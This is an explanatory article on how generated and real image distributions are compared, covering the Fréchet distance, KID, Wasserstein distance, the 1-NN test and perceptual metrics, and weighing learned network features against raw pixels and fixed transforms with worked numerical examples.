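# Learned features or raw pixels for comparing generated and real image distributions

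## How two sets of images are compared through a feature space

An image generator is a model that learns from existing images to produce new ones. The two dominant kinds are generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. In a GAN, one network makes images while a second learns to tell them apart from real ones, and the first improves by making them harder to tell apart. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. To score either kind, researchers usually generate tens of thousands of images and measure the distance between this set and a reference set of real images. The most common measure is the Fréchet distance, which Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, call a de facto standard for generative models across domains, including video. Developers use it to choose architectures and sampling settings,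 so a flaw in the measure can lead to worse generators.

Two sets of images can be compared as raw pixel values, as a fixed transform of the pixels (such as a decomposition into frequencies), or as the internal values that a neural network computes from each image. Most published scores use a network, and the usual defence is that learned features generalise better than pixels. How far this is true depends on the network, which part of it supplies the features, and what "generalise" means.

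### Why the comparison uses samples

The distributions of real and generated images can almost never be compared directly, because that would require knowing the probability of every possible image under each, as Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) explain in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*. We have only a finite collection of images drawn from the real distribution. The generator's density is nearly always intractable, although drawing images from it is easy. Flow-based models, which build an image through invertible steps, are an exception because they give an exact likelihood. Even a known likelihood is an awkward measure, because it depends heavily on the noise assumed in the real data and single samples can dominate it, as Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) observe in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*.

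People can compare generated and real images by eye. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) paid online workers to tell the two apart, and for one model's handwritten digits the workers were right 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the results varied with the task set-up and the workers' motivation, and workers who received feedback on their mistakes became much better at finding flaws. A more basic limitation is that a person judges one picture at a time, so a generator that repeatedly produced the same flawless portrait would do well while missing nearly everything in the reference set.

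### Represent each image, then measure

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) divides the usual procedure for reducing two sets of images to one number into three stages: mapping every image to a point in a feature space, estimating a distribution from each set of points, and measuring how much the two distributions differ. A single formula normally covers the last two stages, so the procedure is simpler to describe as two steps.

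In the representation step, a feature extractor $\phi$ turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. The space of these lists is the feature space, and the distance between two images in it is

$$d(x, x') = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x') \rVert_2 .$$

In the measuring step, a formula turns the two clouds into a score.

Comparing raw pixels skips the representation step. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is already a list of 196,608 numbers, so one can set $\phi(x) = x$ and apply the formula directly. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, note that a similarity function $k$ applied to features is also a similarity function on the images themselves, $K(x,y) = k(\phi(x), \phi(y))$. The score therefore compares images in both cases, and the feature extractor only changes which images count as close.

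Comparing raw pixels also involves a choice about what counts as similar. Euclidean distance on pixels weights every pixel equally and compares each one only with the pixel at the same position, so an image shifted sideways by one pixel can be far from the original. Whether that is a defect depends on what the comparison is meant to detect.

### Layers, pooled vectors and three common networks

A neural network for images is a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the output of the layer before. The layers respond first to edges and texture and later to objects and scenes. To use a trained network as a feature extractor, evaluators feed it an image and take the values, called activations, at a chosen layer. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid with one number per learned pattern for each region of the image. Pooling averages each pattern's numbers over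 all regions. The last grid in Inception-v3 has 8 by 8 regions and 2,048 patterns, so pooling produces a vector of 2,048 numbers that records how strongly each pattern is present but not where. Vision transformers, a later design, divide the image into patches and compute one vector per patch plus an extra one for the whole image, which evaluators often use as the features.

Three networks recur in the literature, each trained differently. Google's Inception-v3 learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into 1,000 categories. It computes its category scores from the pooled vector in one linear step, so the vector has to contain the information that separates the categories. OpenAI's CLIP learned from images paired with captions. Its image and text networks were trained together so that an image and its own caption end up close together and mismatched pairs end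 up far apart. Meta's DINOv2 used neither labels nor captions. It was trained to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, with a slowly updated copy of the network supplying the targets, and to predict the outputs for patches hidden from it. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) includes all three among its representatives of supervised, vision-language and self-supervised training.

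Very roughly, Inception-v3 places two images close together if they would receive similar category scores, CLIP does so if similar captions would suit them, and DINOv2 does so if they share the content that remains after cropping. None of the three was trained to judge generated images.

### The scores

The Inception Score is the oldest of the common network-based scores, and the odd one out. Salimans and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a substitute for human annotators. Inception assigns each generated image $x$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for every category $y$, and averaging these over all generated images gives $p(y)$. The score is

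$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\Big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities departs from another. The score is 1 when every image gets the same probabilities. It reaches its maximum, the number of categories, when the network is certain about every image and all categories turn up equally often. High is good.

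The formula does not use the real images. On photographs of bedrooms, Bińkowski and colleagues found that real test images scored 2.36 and images from a small GAN scored 3.46, even though the GAN's images were far from the real ones by both of their other measures. All the other scores below compare generated images with a reference set.

**The Fréchet distance.** Heusel and colleagues began from a general fact: two distributions coincide when every function in a rich enough family has the same average under both. Polynomials form such a family. They took polynomials of Inception's features and, for practical reasons, stopped at degree two, which leaves the mean and the covariance (how each feature varies, and varies together with every other). They then treated each cloud as a Gaussian, the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions beyond those two quantities. For any feature extractor,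 with means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ of the real and generated features,

$$\mathrm{FD}_\phi = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Using the last pooling layer of Inception-v3 as $\phi$ gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), and using DINOv2 features gives FD-DINOv2. Lower values are better for both.

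A case with one feature shows what the formula does. Covariances are then ordinary variances, and the trace term becomes $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, so

$$\mathrm{FD} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2 .$$

Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, represent each Gaussian as a point on a plane whose axes are mean and standard deviation. The formula gives the squared straight-line distance between two such points. Suppose eight real images have the feature values 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. Generator A produces eight images whose feature values are 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The squared distance is $(4-5)^2 + (2-1)^2 = 2$.

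Now suppose generator B produces 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8. The mean is 4, the variance is $(16+16)/8 = 4$ and the standard deviation is 2, so the distance from the real set is exactly 0, although none of B's values occur among the real images. The Fréchet distance compares only the means and covariances of the two clouds. Inception features are certainly not Gaussian. Bińkowski and colleagues note that they are never negative and that typically about 2% of them are exactly zero.

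A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and with too few images the estimated distance comes out too high. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for which they presume the true distance is close to zero. With 10,000 images the estimate was still about 8.1. FIDs are therefore comparable only at equal sample sizes, and sometimes not even then. Bińkowski and colleagues also built an example with 2,048 features in which estimates from 50,000 samples reliably ranked two models in the wrong order.

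A single FID value also doesn't show which features contribute to it. Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. The FID between images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used text-to-image model, and photographs from the COCO collection was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions contributed 24% of it. That direction corresponded mostly to how simple a picture's composition was.

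Raw Fréchet distances from different feature spaces can differ by orders of magnitude, so they cannot be set side by side. Yang and colleagues divide by what real images achieve:

$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated}, \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation}, \text{training})} .$$

ImageNet's validation images, which are real photographs held out from the training set, have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. A generator with an FID of 3.31 has an FD ratio of about 2 (3.31 / 1.68).

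**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This distance skips the Gaussian and works with pairs. A kernel $k$ gives the similarity of two feature vectors, and

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(r, r') + \mathbb{E}\,k(g, g') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(r, g),$$

where $r, r'$ are features of two real images and $g, g'$ of two generated ones. In words: average similarity within each set, minus twice the average similarity across them. If the sets match, the terms cancel. Leaving out the pairs that match an image with itself gives an estimate without systematic error, and that estimate can dip slightly below zero. Bińkowski and colleagues applied it to Inception features with the kernel $k(x,y) = (\tfrac{1}{d}x^{\mathsf T}y + 1)^3$, $d$ being the number of features, and named the result the Kernel Inception Distance, KID.

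What MMD leaves out depends on the kernel. With one feature, the cubic kernel expands to $x^3y^3 + 3x^2y^2 + 3xy + 1$, and the whole distance reduces to

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2 ,$$

where $\Delta m_j$ is the difference between the two sets' averages of the $j$-th power. Treating each list of eight as a complete distribution, generator A gets 895. Generator B gets 0 again, because its first three moments (4, 20 and 112) equal those of the real set. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026) attaches the same warning to its own KID results: a low value need not mean that the predictions cover the full distribution. A Gaussian kernel would in principle register any difference at all, but its values decay exponentially with distance, and Bińkowski and colleagues report that this causes serious problems in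 high dimensions.

**The Wasserstein distance** is the least total effort that turns one set into the other:

$$W(P_r, P_g) = \inf_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(r,g)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert r - g \rVert .$$

The variable $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of matching real with generated images. For two sets of equal size, each generated image is paired with a real one so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. Generator A has four values to move by 2 and four already in place, so its distance is 1. Generator B has to move all eight by 2, so its distance is 2. B is therefore worse than A by this measure, the reverse of the Fréchet ranking. The two measures are related, since the Fréchet distance is the squared Wasserstein distance of order two between the fitted Gaussians, where order two means that squared distances are averaged. By a theorem that Peyré and Cuturi cite, it never exceeds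 the squared order-two distance between the actual distributions. For B, the squared distance is 4 between the actual distributions and 0 between the Gaussians.

With unlimited images, the Wasserstein distance would capture every difference between the two distributions that the feature extractor preserves, but it needs many images to work well. Xu and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 it could not distinguish a GAN's output from real photographs, and the time needed to compute it exactly grows with the cube of the sample size.

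**The 1-NN test** mixes equal numbers of real and generated images, finds each image's nearest neighbour, and guesses that the image comes from the same set as its neighbour. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the guess is right about 50% of the time. Accuracy near 100% means that the sets are separate. Accuracy below 50% is a sign of copying, and a generator that reproduced every real image exactly would bring it to 0%. In the example, all eight real values have an identical value in their own set, as do B's six 4s, while B's 0 and 8 lie closest to real values. The guess is right 14 times out of 16, or 87.5%, so this test detects the difference that the Fréchet distance and the cubic kernel both missed.

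Nearest-neighbour accuracy does not account for how far away the neighbour is. When a GAN's output bunches around a few typical pictures, both real and generated images tend to have generated images as their nearest neighbours. Accuracy is then low for real images and high for generated ones, and the average can look acceptable. Xu and colleagues advise reporting the two accuracies separately.

All of these distances are computed only from feature vectors, so they cannot recover information that $\phi$ discards. If $\phi$ maps a sharp image and a subtly damaged one to the same vector, replacing one with the other changes none of the distances.

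### What "generalise" can mean

The claim that learned features generalise better than pixels runs together properties that need separate evidence.

One desirable property of a score for comparing two sets of images is insensitivity to changes that do not affect their content. Xu and colleagues tested this with two separate sets of 2,000 real images, shifting a growing share of the images in one set by up to 4 pixels or rotating them by up to 15 degrees. The content stays the same, so a score with this property should stay flat as the share grows.

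Features learned on one kind of image may not stay informative on another. A network trained on ImageNet photographs may have to score faces, X-rays or handwritten digits, and Naeem and colleagues warn that pretrained features often behave unexpectedly as images become less like natural photographs. Raw pixels have the advantage of not depending on training data. Training on photographs may usefully teach a network to disregard small shifts, but the same training may also teach it to disregard a faint shadow on an X-ray that would matter to a radiologist.

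A generator is also said to generalise if it makes new images instead of reproducing its training set. One can test for this by checking whether its output lies closer to the training images than to real images held back from training. *M3-Score* (2026), a set of measures for generated radiology images, scores memorisation separately from fidelity. This kind of generalisation is a property of the generator, whichever feature space is used to measure it. The dispute between pixels and learned features concerns only whether a feature space ignores irrelevant changes and whether it transfers.

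## The case for learned features

Few papers state the whole argument for measuring distances in a learned feature space. Naeem and colleagues come close when they explain why evaluators adopted networks trained on ImageNet. Two images that look identical can be far apart in pixel space, whereas distances between network features seemed a sensible approximation of human judgements of similarity.

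1. Euclidean distance between pixel values does not follow visible similarity.
2. A distance between sets of images that rests on pixel distance inherits the fault.
3. Networks trained on large image collections learn to ignore changes that do not matter, and what they learn carries over to new images.
4. Evaluators should therefore measure distances between sets in the feature space of such a network.

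Arithmetic mostly settles the first two steps, but the third is a claim about what training does, which only experiments can test.

### A striped image and a grey one

Suppose a 32 by 32 greyscale image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). If it is shifted sideways by one pixel, the pattern looks the same, but black and white swap, so all 1,024 pixels differ by 1. The Euclidean distance between the pixels of the original and the shifted copy is $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, the largest possible for two images of this size. A flat grey image with the value 0.5 everywhere has no stripes, but each of its pixels differs from the original by only 0.5, so its distance from the original is $\sqrt{1024 \times 0.25} = 16$, half that of the shifted copy.

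Now replace the pixels with a single hand-made feature, the mean absolute difference between neighbouring columns.

| Image | Pixel distance from the original | Feature value | Feature distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original stripes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes shifted by one pixel | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat grey | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| One-pixel chequerboard | 22.6 | 1 | 0 |

The feature puts the shifted copy at distance 0 and the grey image at distance 1, as a viewer would want. It requires no training, only the knowledge that a sideways shift doesn't matter here. But it cannot distinguish stripes from a chequerboard.

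One-pixel stripes are a worst case. If the stripes are $w$ pixels wide, a one-pixel shift flips only one column in $w$, and the distance falls to $32/\sqrt{w}$. The distance to the grey image stays at 16. The two distances are equal when the stripes are four pixels wide, and with broader stripes pixel distance ranks the images correctly.

Photographs contain both fine texture and broad smooth areas, so how badly pixel distance compares them has to be measured. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) cropped the top-left 28 by 28 pixels from each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. They then moved the cropping window one pixel down and one to the right, four times, and searched the original crops for the nearest neighbour of each moved crop. The correct match was always the crop from the same photograph. In one of their examples,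 a move of two pixels was enough for the search to return a different photograph, although the image looked almost unchanged. They add that such mismatches become more likely as the collection grows.

Researchers often printed generated images beside their nearest training images to show that a model had not memorised its data. Theis and colleagues worried that a model storing slightly shifted copies would pass this check, so they suggested finding the neighbours with a perceptual metric, a distance designed to agree with human vision.

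Pixel distance overstates small shifts and understates blur. Zhang, Isola and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) that blurring an image changes it greatly for a viewer but very little in Euclidean distance.

### From pairs of images to sets

Xu and colleagues note that the 1-NN test, the Wasserstein distance and MMD with a Gaussian kernel use the images only through the distances between pairs. Any flaw in pixel distance therefore affects all three when they are computed on raw pixels. The Fréchet distance is computed from means and covariances, but it is a squared Wasserstein distance between fitted Gaussians, so in pixel space it also depends on squared pixel distances.

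Suppose every image in the reference set is the striped image that begins with a black column. One generator always produces the shifted version and another always produces flat grey. Each set contains only one distinct image, so the covariances are zero and the Fréchet distance is the squared distance between the means. On raw pixels, this distance is $32^2 = 1024$ for the stripes and $16^2 = 256$ for the grey. On the hand-made feature, it is 0 for the stripes and 1 for the grey.

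A real collection would contain the pattern in more than one position, so let half of the reference images begin with black and half with white. The mean reference image is now flat grey. Each pixel has variance 0.25, which gives a total of 256. The two generators are as before, with no variance of their own, and their distances are

$$\mathrm{FD}_{\text{stripes}} = 256 + 256 = 512, \qquad \mathrm{FD}_{\text{grey}} = 0 + 256 = 256 .$$

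The grey generator's distance is still half the striped generator's, even though half of the reference images are identical to the striped generator's images. On the hand-made feature, the distances remain 0 and 1.

The factor of two holds for any group of images. If a group of real images has average $c$, and its members lie at an average squared distance $V$ from $c$, then two members picked at random lie at an average squared distance $2V$ from each other. A blurred average is therefore closer, on average, to a new real image than another real image is. This is true in any Euclidean space, including feature spaces. In pixel space, however, the average is an image that a generator can produce, whereas in a good feature space the blurred image's features differ from the average of the sharp images' features. For example, the grey image has the feature value 0, while the average over the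 striped images is 1.

Theis and colleagues found the same effect with handwritten digits. The usual substitute for a likelihood at the time was the Parzen window estimate, which places a small Gaussian bump on each generated image and computes the density that the bumps jointly assign to test images. It compares images only by pixel distance. Real training digits scored 243 and a GAN's digits scored 225, where higher is better. Theis and colleagues then sorted the training digits into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster averages, drawn at random, as "generated" images. These scored 313, higher than the real digits.

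That failure is partly due to the Parzen method. In the same paper, even with very many samples, the Parzen estimate stayed far from the true likelihood for a Gaussian fitted to patches of only 6 by 6 pixels, where the true value can be calculated. The result is still a reason for caution about scores that reward closeness in pixel space.

The flaws of pixel distance between individual images carry over, in practice, to pixel-based distances between sets of images. Every generator is imperfect, and the score is meant to rank them, but pixel distance distorts that ranking. The exception would be a generator that reproduced the real distribution exactly. It would score zero in pixel space, as in any other space, because shifted images would be equally common in both sets.

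### Too many pixels for a covariance matrix

Learned features also have a statistical advantage that does not depend on human perception. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, 96 times as many as Inception's features, and their covariance matrix has about 19.3 billion distinct entries, against 2.1 million for Inception's. Evaluators usually generate 50,000 images. A covariance matrix estimated from that many images can have nonzero variance in at most 49,999 directions, so the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 146,609 others, however much the real images vary there.

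The formulas that correct FID for small samples also assume more images than dimensions. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) gives one in which the leading part of the error is inversely proportional to the number of images. Fifty thousand images are easily enough for Inception features and for the 1,024 features of DINOv2, but not for pixels.

In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out how many generated images are needed to estimate this distance. They assume Gaussian features, scaled so that no direction has a variance above 1, and a reference set whose mean and covariance are known exactly. With $d$ features and $n$ generated images, the bias of the usual estimate can be as large as a constant times $d^2/n$. The number of images required therefore grows with $d^2$, which is about 4 million for Inception features and 39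 billion for pixels, before constant factors.

One better estimator computes the distance on a third of the images and again on the other two thirds, then subtracts the smaller set's result from twice the larger set's. This cancels the leading part of the bias. In tests on seven ImageNet generators, a refined version of this method was about as accurate with 10,000 images as the older version with 50,000. Bińkowski and colleagues proved that no estimator of FID can remove the bias completely.

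Chen and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least $d/(128\epsilon^2)$ images to estimate the distance to within $\epsilon$, for $\epsilon$ below 1/8. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 1,600 images with Inception features and 153,600 with raw pixels. Under those assumptions, 50,000 images are too few to reach that accuracy with raw pixels.

But the assumptions allow the variance to spread over all 196,608 directions, and photographs are not like that. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so most of the variance lies in far fewer directions. The leading term in Chen and colleagues' expansion shows how much this matters. If a generator is perfect and its images vary equally, with variance $v$, in $r$ directions and not at all in the others, the expected error is about

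$$\frac{r(r+1)}{4n}\,v .$$

With 50,000 images, this gives $21v$ for 2,048 directions but $1.25v$ for 500. Estimating a pixel covariance matrix entry by entry is hopeless, but a Fréchet distance on pixels may be easier to estimate than the raw count suggests.

The statistical argument only favours having few numbers per image, wherever they come from. Shrinking each colour image to 32 by 32 pixels, for example, leaves 3,072 values without any training. The argument also doesn't apply to MMD or the 1-NN test, which don't estimate a covariance.

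### Why training should help

Heusel and colleagues moved from pixels to Inception because they wanted "vision-relevant features". The fuller reasoning comes from research on representation learning, the study of how networks can learn useful descriptions of data. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) set it out in *Representation Learning*, a review that evaluators still cite.

Many learning methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and methods with a Gaussian kernel, assume only that similar inputs have similar answers. They interpolate between training examples, so they need examples near every place where the answer changes. Images result from several interacting causes, such as light sources and the shapes and materials of objects. In raw pixel space, the number of places where the answer changes may grow exponentially with the number of causes.

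Features that a network can reuse distinguish more kinds of image than the same number of clusters. Ten clusters distinguish ten kinds, while ten yes-or-no features distinguish up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, because each feature helps to describe many images that are far apart in pixel space. Depth increases this reuse, since later layers build their features from earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues expect the later, more abstract features to be unaffected by most local changes in the input. Convolutional networks have some of this invariance by design, because pooling discards small differences in position.

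They also expect features to carry over to new tasks. Different tasks on the same kind of data depend on overlapping sets of causes, so a network that has captured the causes for one task has also captured some of the causes for another. They call this a hypothesis and offer evidence for it, including two transfer-learning competitions in 2011 won by methods that learned their own features. The argument applies to distances because kernel methods need what the review calls "a feature space in which naive similarity metrics suffice", and the authors propose to learn that space from data.

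This is a good reason to expect learned features to help, but the argument was about prediction. A classifier trained on a network's features can learn which ones to rely on and which to disregard. The Fréchet distance does no such learning and adds up differences over all 2,048 features, so those with the largest values count most, whether or not they matter. A feature space can therefore work very well for training classifiers but poorly for plain Euclidean distance.

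Bengio and colleagues also give the main caveat to their case. Making a feature unaffected by some change means throwing information away, and it is often hard to know beforehand which changes will matter. They advised separating the causes of variation from each other and discarding as little information as practical. A network trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 categories is not rewarded for doing either.

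### Testing feature distances against human judgement

By 2018, researchers were already using distances between the activations of VGG, an ImageNet classifier, to train other networks to produce images, but nobody had systematically checked how well those distances matched human perception. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly that year.

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric" (2018) collected about 484,000 human judgements of image similarity. For each one, a patch of 64 by 64 pixels from a photograph was altered in two different ways, and an online worker chose the version closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, compression, colour changes, shifts and warps, and artefacts from 96 small networks trained for the purpose. Further test sets used the output of real systems for sharpening, colourising and interpolating images. The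 patches were kept small so that people would judge low-level similarity and not what the picture was about.

To get a distance from a network, they fed it both patches and compared the activations at several layers, position by position:

$$D(a, b) = \sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{N_\ell} \sum_{p} \sum_{c} \big[\, w_{\ell c}\,(a_{\ell p c} - b_{\ell p c}) \,\big]^2 .$$

Here $a_{\ell p c}$ is the original patch's activation for feature $c$ at position $p$ of layer $\ell$, after scaling the vector of activations at each position to length 1, and $b_{\ell p c}$ is the corresponding value for the altered patch. $N_\ell$ is the number of positions in the layer's grid, and $w_{\ell c}$ is the weight of feature $c$ in that layer. If the network is used unmodified, all the weights are 1.

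A distance's score is the share of workers who made the same choice. If four of five workers preferred one version, a distance that picks that version scores 80%. People also score below 100%, because they disagree with each other. With a four-to-one split, two randomly chosen people agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time. Guessing scores 50%.

| Distance | All six test sets (%) | Conventional distortions (%) | Colourised patches (%) |
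|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance on pixels | 63.2 | 59.9 | 63.5 |
| SSIM, a hand-designed similarity measure | 63.1 | 60.3 | 58.1 |
| Network with random weights | 64.3 | 60.5 | 62.8 |
| Network with weights set by clustering, no labels | 66.6 | 66.6 | 63.1 |
| BiGAN, trained without labels | 68.4 | 69.8 | 63.7 |
| VGG, trained on ImageNet labels | 67.0 | 70.1 | 60.2 |
| AlexNet, trained on ImageNet labels | 68.9 | 70.6 | 65.0 |
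| People | 73.9 | 80.8 | 68.8 |

Overall, AlexNet closes a little over half of the gap between pixel distance and human performance. Networks trained without labels do about as well as classifiers, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on ImageNet's categories. The random network scores only about one point higher than pixel distance.

Learned features have the largest advantage on conventional distortions, which include shifts and warps, the changes that pixel distance handles worst. On colourised patches, which line up exactly with their originals, VGG does worse than plain pixel distance. On TID2013, an older collection of distorted images, a hand-designed measure narrowly beat AlexNet. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the outcome was different on their own data because it includes geometric distortions.

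Workers might have decided for themselves which kind of similarity to judge, so a second experiment used a question with a correct answer. Workers saw two patches for a second each and said whether the patches were the same. Distances that did well on one test also did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.93 across methods.

Another result supports the idea that features learned for one purpose can serve another. When Zhang and colleagues retrained whole networks on the human judgements, the networks improved on the kinds of distortion in the training data, but AlexNet dropped from 65.0% to 64.3% on the output of real systems. Leaving the network unchanged and learning only the weights $w_{\ell c}$ raised the original 65.0% to 65.3%. This calibrated distance became widely used under the name LPIPS.

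Later work has weakened two of the paper's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found that networks better at recognising objects also tended to match human judgement better, with a correlation of 0.64. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites a 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues in which better classifiers could give worse perceptual distances. The 2023 paper also questions whether a perceptual metric needs deep features, and proposes one that describes each image through linear prediction. So the evidence that pixel distance is a poor guide to human judgements of similarity is firmer than the evidence that only a trained network can replace it.

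### From patches to a score for sets

Evaluators usually cite the 2018 study as evidence for the fourth step, but it did not test the distance that FID uses. Its distance compares features position by position and combines several layers, including early ones, whereas FID averages features over all positions in one late layer. Zhang and colleagues also did not test Inception, and their participants judged pairs of small patches, while FID compares sets of whole images.

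Agreement on pairs does not guarantee that a score for sets will track image quality. Lee and Kim found that when Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses more denoising steps, its images score better on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but their FID against COCO photographs gets worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID lies along the direction they identified with simple composition. With more steps, the images drift further towards single, uncluttered subjects, while COCO is full of cluttered scenes. Simple composition is also the largest contributor with DINOv2 features, at 14% of the distance.

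FID is defensible here because the generated set visibly differs from COCO, and a distance between sets should reflect that. But a developer who takes a rising FID to mean falling quality would be wrong, and better agreement with human judgements of single pairs would not prevent that mistake.

The claim that learned features carry over to new images has less support than its frequent repetition suggests. In *Topology Distance*, Horak, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi (2020) attributed their score's better behaviour on features to "better generalisation of learned features than raw pixels", citing the review by Bengio and colleagues, but they did not test that explanation. Zhang and colleagues did test whether features learned for recognising objects transfer to judging similarity. However, their classifiers were trained on photographs, and every patch that people judged also came from photographs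 or video.

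## The case for pixels and fixed transforms

A feature extractor can map different images to the same features, so a distance of zero in feature space doesn't prove that the real and generated distributions are equal. Raw pixels preserve all the information in an image, as does any invertible fixed transform.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a precise version of this argument. Many measures of how far a distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$, have the form

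$$D_f(P \Vert Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right),$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one of these f-divergences. Another is the total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. Let $P_\phi$ and $Q_\phi$ be the distributions of the features. The data-processing inequality is

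$$D_f(P_\phi \Vert Q_\phi) \le D_f(P \Vert Q).$$

When an extractor maps several images to the same feature value, the ratio $p/q$ at that value is an average of the ratios for those images. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function.

The eight real values used earlier were 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6, and generator A produced 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6. Their total variation distance is 1/2. An extractor that gives 2 and 4 the same feature value reduces the distance to 0.

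*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) applies the same inequality to image quality. Features computed from the image alone cannot contain more information about its quality than the image does. The paper also claims, on empirical grounds, that training a network for recognition makes its features insensitive to texture, sharpness and local coherence, which people notice.

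But the inequality does not cover the Fréchet distance. That distance depends on the units of the features, so doubling every feature quadruples it. It also uses only means and covariances. Generator B produced 0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 8, and its Fréchet distance from the real values was 0. Now let the extractor be $\phi(x) = |x - 4|$, which merges 2 with 6 and 0 with 8. The real features are all 2. B's features are 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4, with mean 1 and variance 3. The Fréchet distance is now

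$$(2 - 1)^2 + (0 - \sqrt{3})^2 = 4 .$$

The extractor discarded information, and the score improved because an existing difference between the distributions moved into the mean and variance, where the Fréchet formula could measure it. The squared order-two Wasserstein distance between the actual distributions is 4 both before and after extraction, so the extractor did not move them further apart.

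The information-loss argument therefore favours pixels only when the distance uses all the information in them, as the Wasserstein distance does. Such distances need very large samples. With the Fréchet distance, a lossy extractor can be better or worse than raw pixels.

### No training set and no choice of network

There is also a practical argument for pixels and fixed transforms: the categories a network learned can influence a comparison that has nothing to do with them. In *Fréchet Wavelet Distance*, Veeramacheneni, Wolter and colleagues (2023) compared three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else. Inception features placed two photographs of different people closest together, apparently because the network labelled both "microphone" and the third "groom". With a fixed transform, the two photographs of the same person were close. This is a single hand-picked example,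 so it proves little.

Replacing Inception with a network trained on more varied images may reduce the problem, but evaluators cannot always check what those images include. Meta has not released DINOv2's training set, so Veeramacheneni and colleagues could only speculate about whether it included satellite pictures. Fixed transforms avoid this uncertainty because they have no training set.

A fixed transform can work at the image's own resolution. Inception takes inputs of 299 by 299 pixels, so evaluators shrink a 512 by 512 image to about a third of its pixels before computing FID. A fixed transform also takes little compute. Veeramacheneni and colleagues processed 1,923 images per second with their wavelet transform, compared with 526 with Inception and 53 with DINOv2.

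### Scores on raw values

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018), in *Geometry Score*, compared sets of images by their shape in pixel space. They assume that the images of a collection lie on a curved surface within that space, and they estimate how many loops the surface has. The method needs only the Euclidean distances within each set:

1. Pick 64 images at random as landmarks.
2. Join a group of landmarks if some image in the set is about as close to each of them as to any landmark outside the group. A tolerance $\alpha$ defines "about".
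3. Raise $\alpha$ from zero to a fixed maximum. Landmarks join into edges and triangles, and loops appear and then fill in.
4. Record the fraction of the range of $\alpha$ over which there were no loops, one loop, two loops and so on.
5. Repeat with new landmarks, 10,000 times by default, and average the fractions.
6. Do the same for the other set, and add up the squared differences between the two lists of fractions.

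Suppose $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 10, with one loop present from 3 to 8 and another from 5 to 6. There are no loops for 0.5 of the range, one loop for 0.4 and two for 0.1. If the generated set never forms a loop, its fractions are 1, 0 and 0, and the score is $0.5^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.42$.

Khrulkov and Oseledets trained a GAN on celebrity photographs and deliberately weakened a second one until its output lost almost all variety. The good model's score fell quickly during training, to 0.014, while the weak model's stayed high. The Inception Score did not show this difference. They also applied the method to simulated readings from a particle detector, for which a network trained on photographs would be an odd choice.

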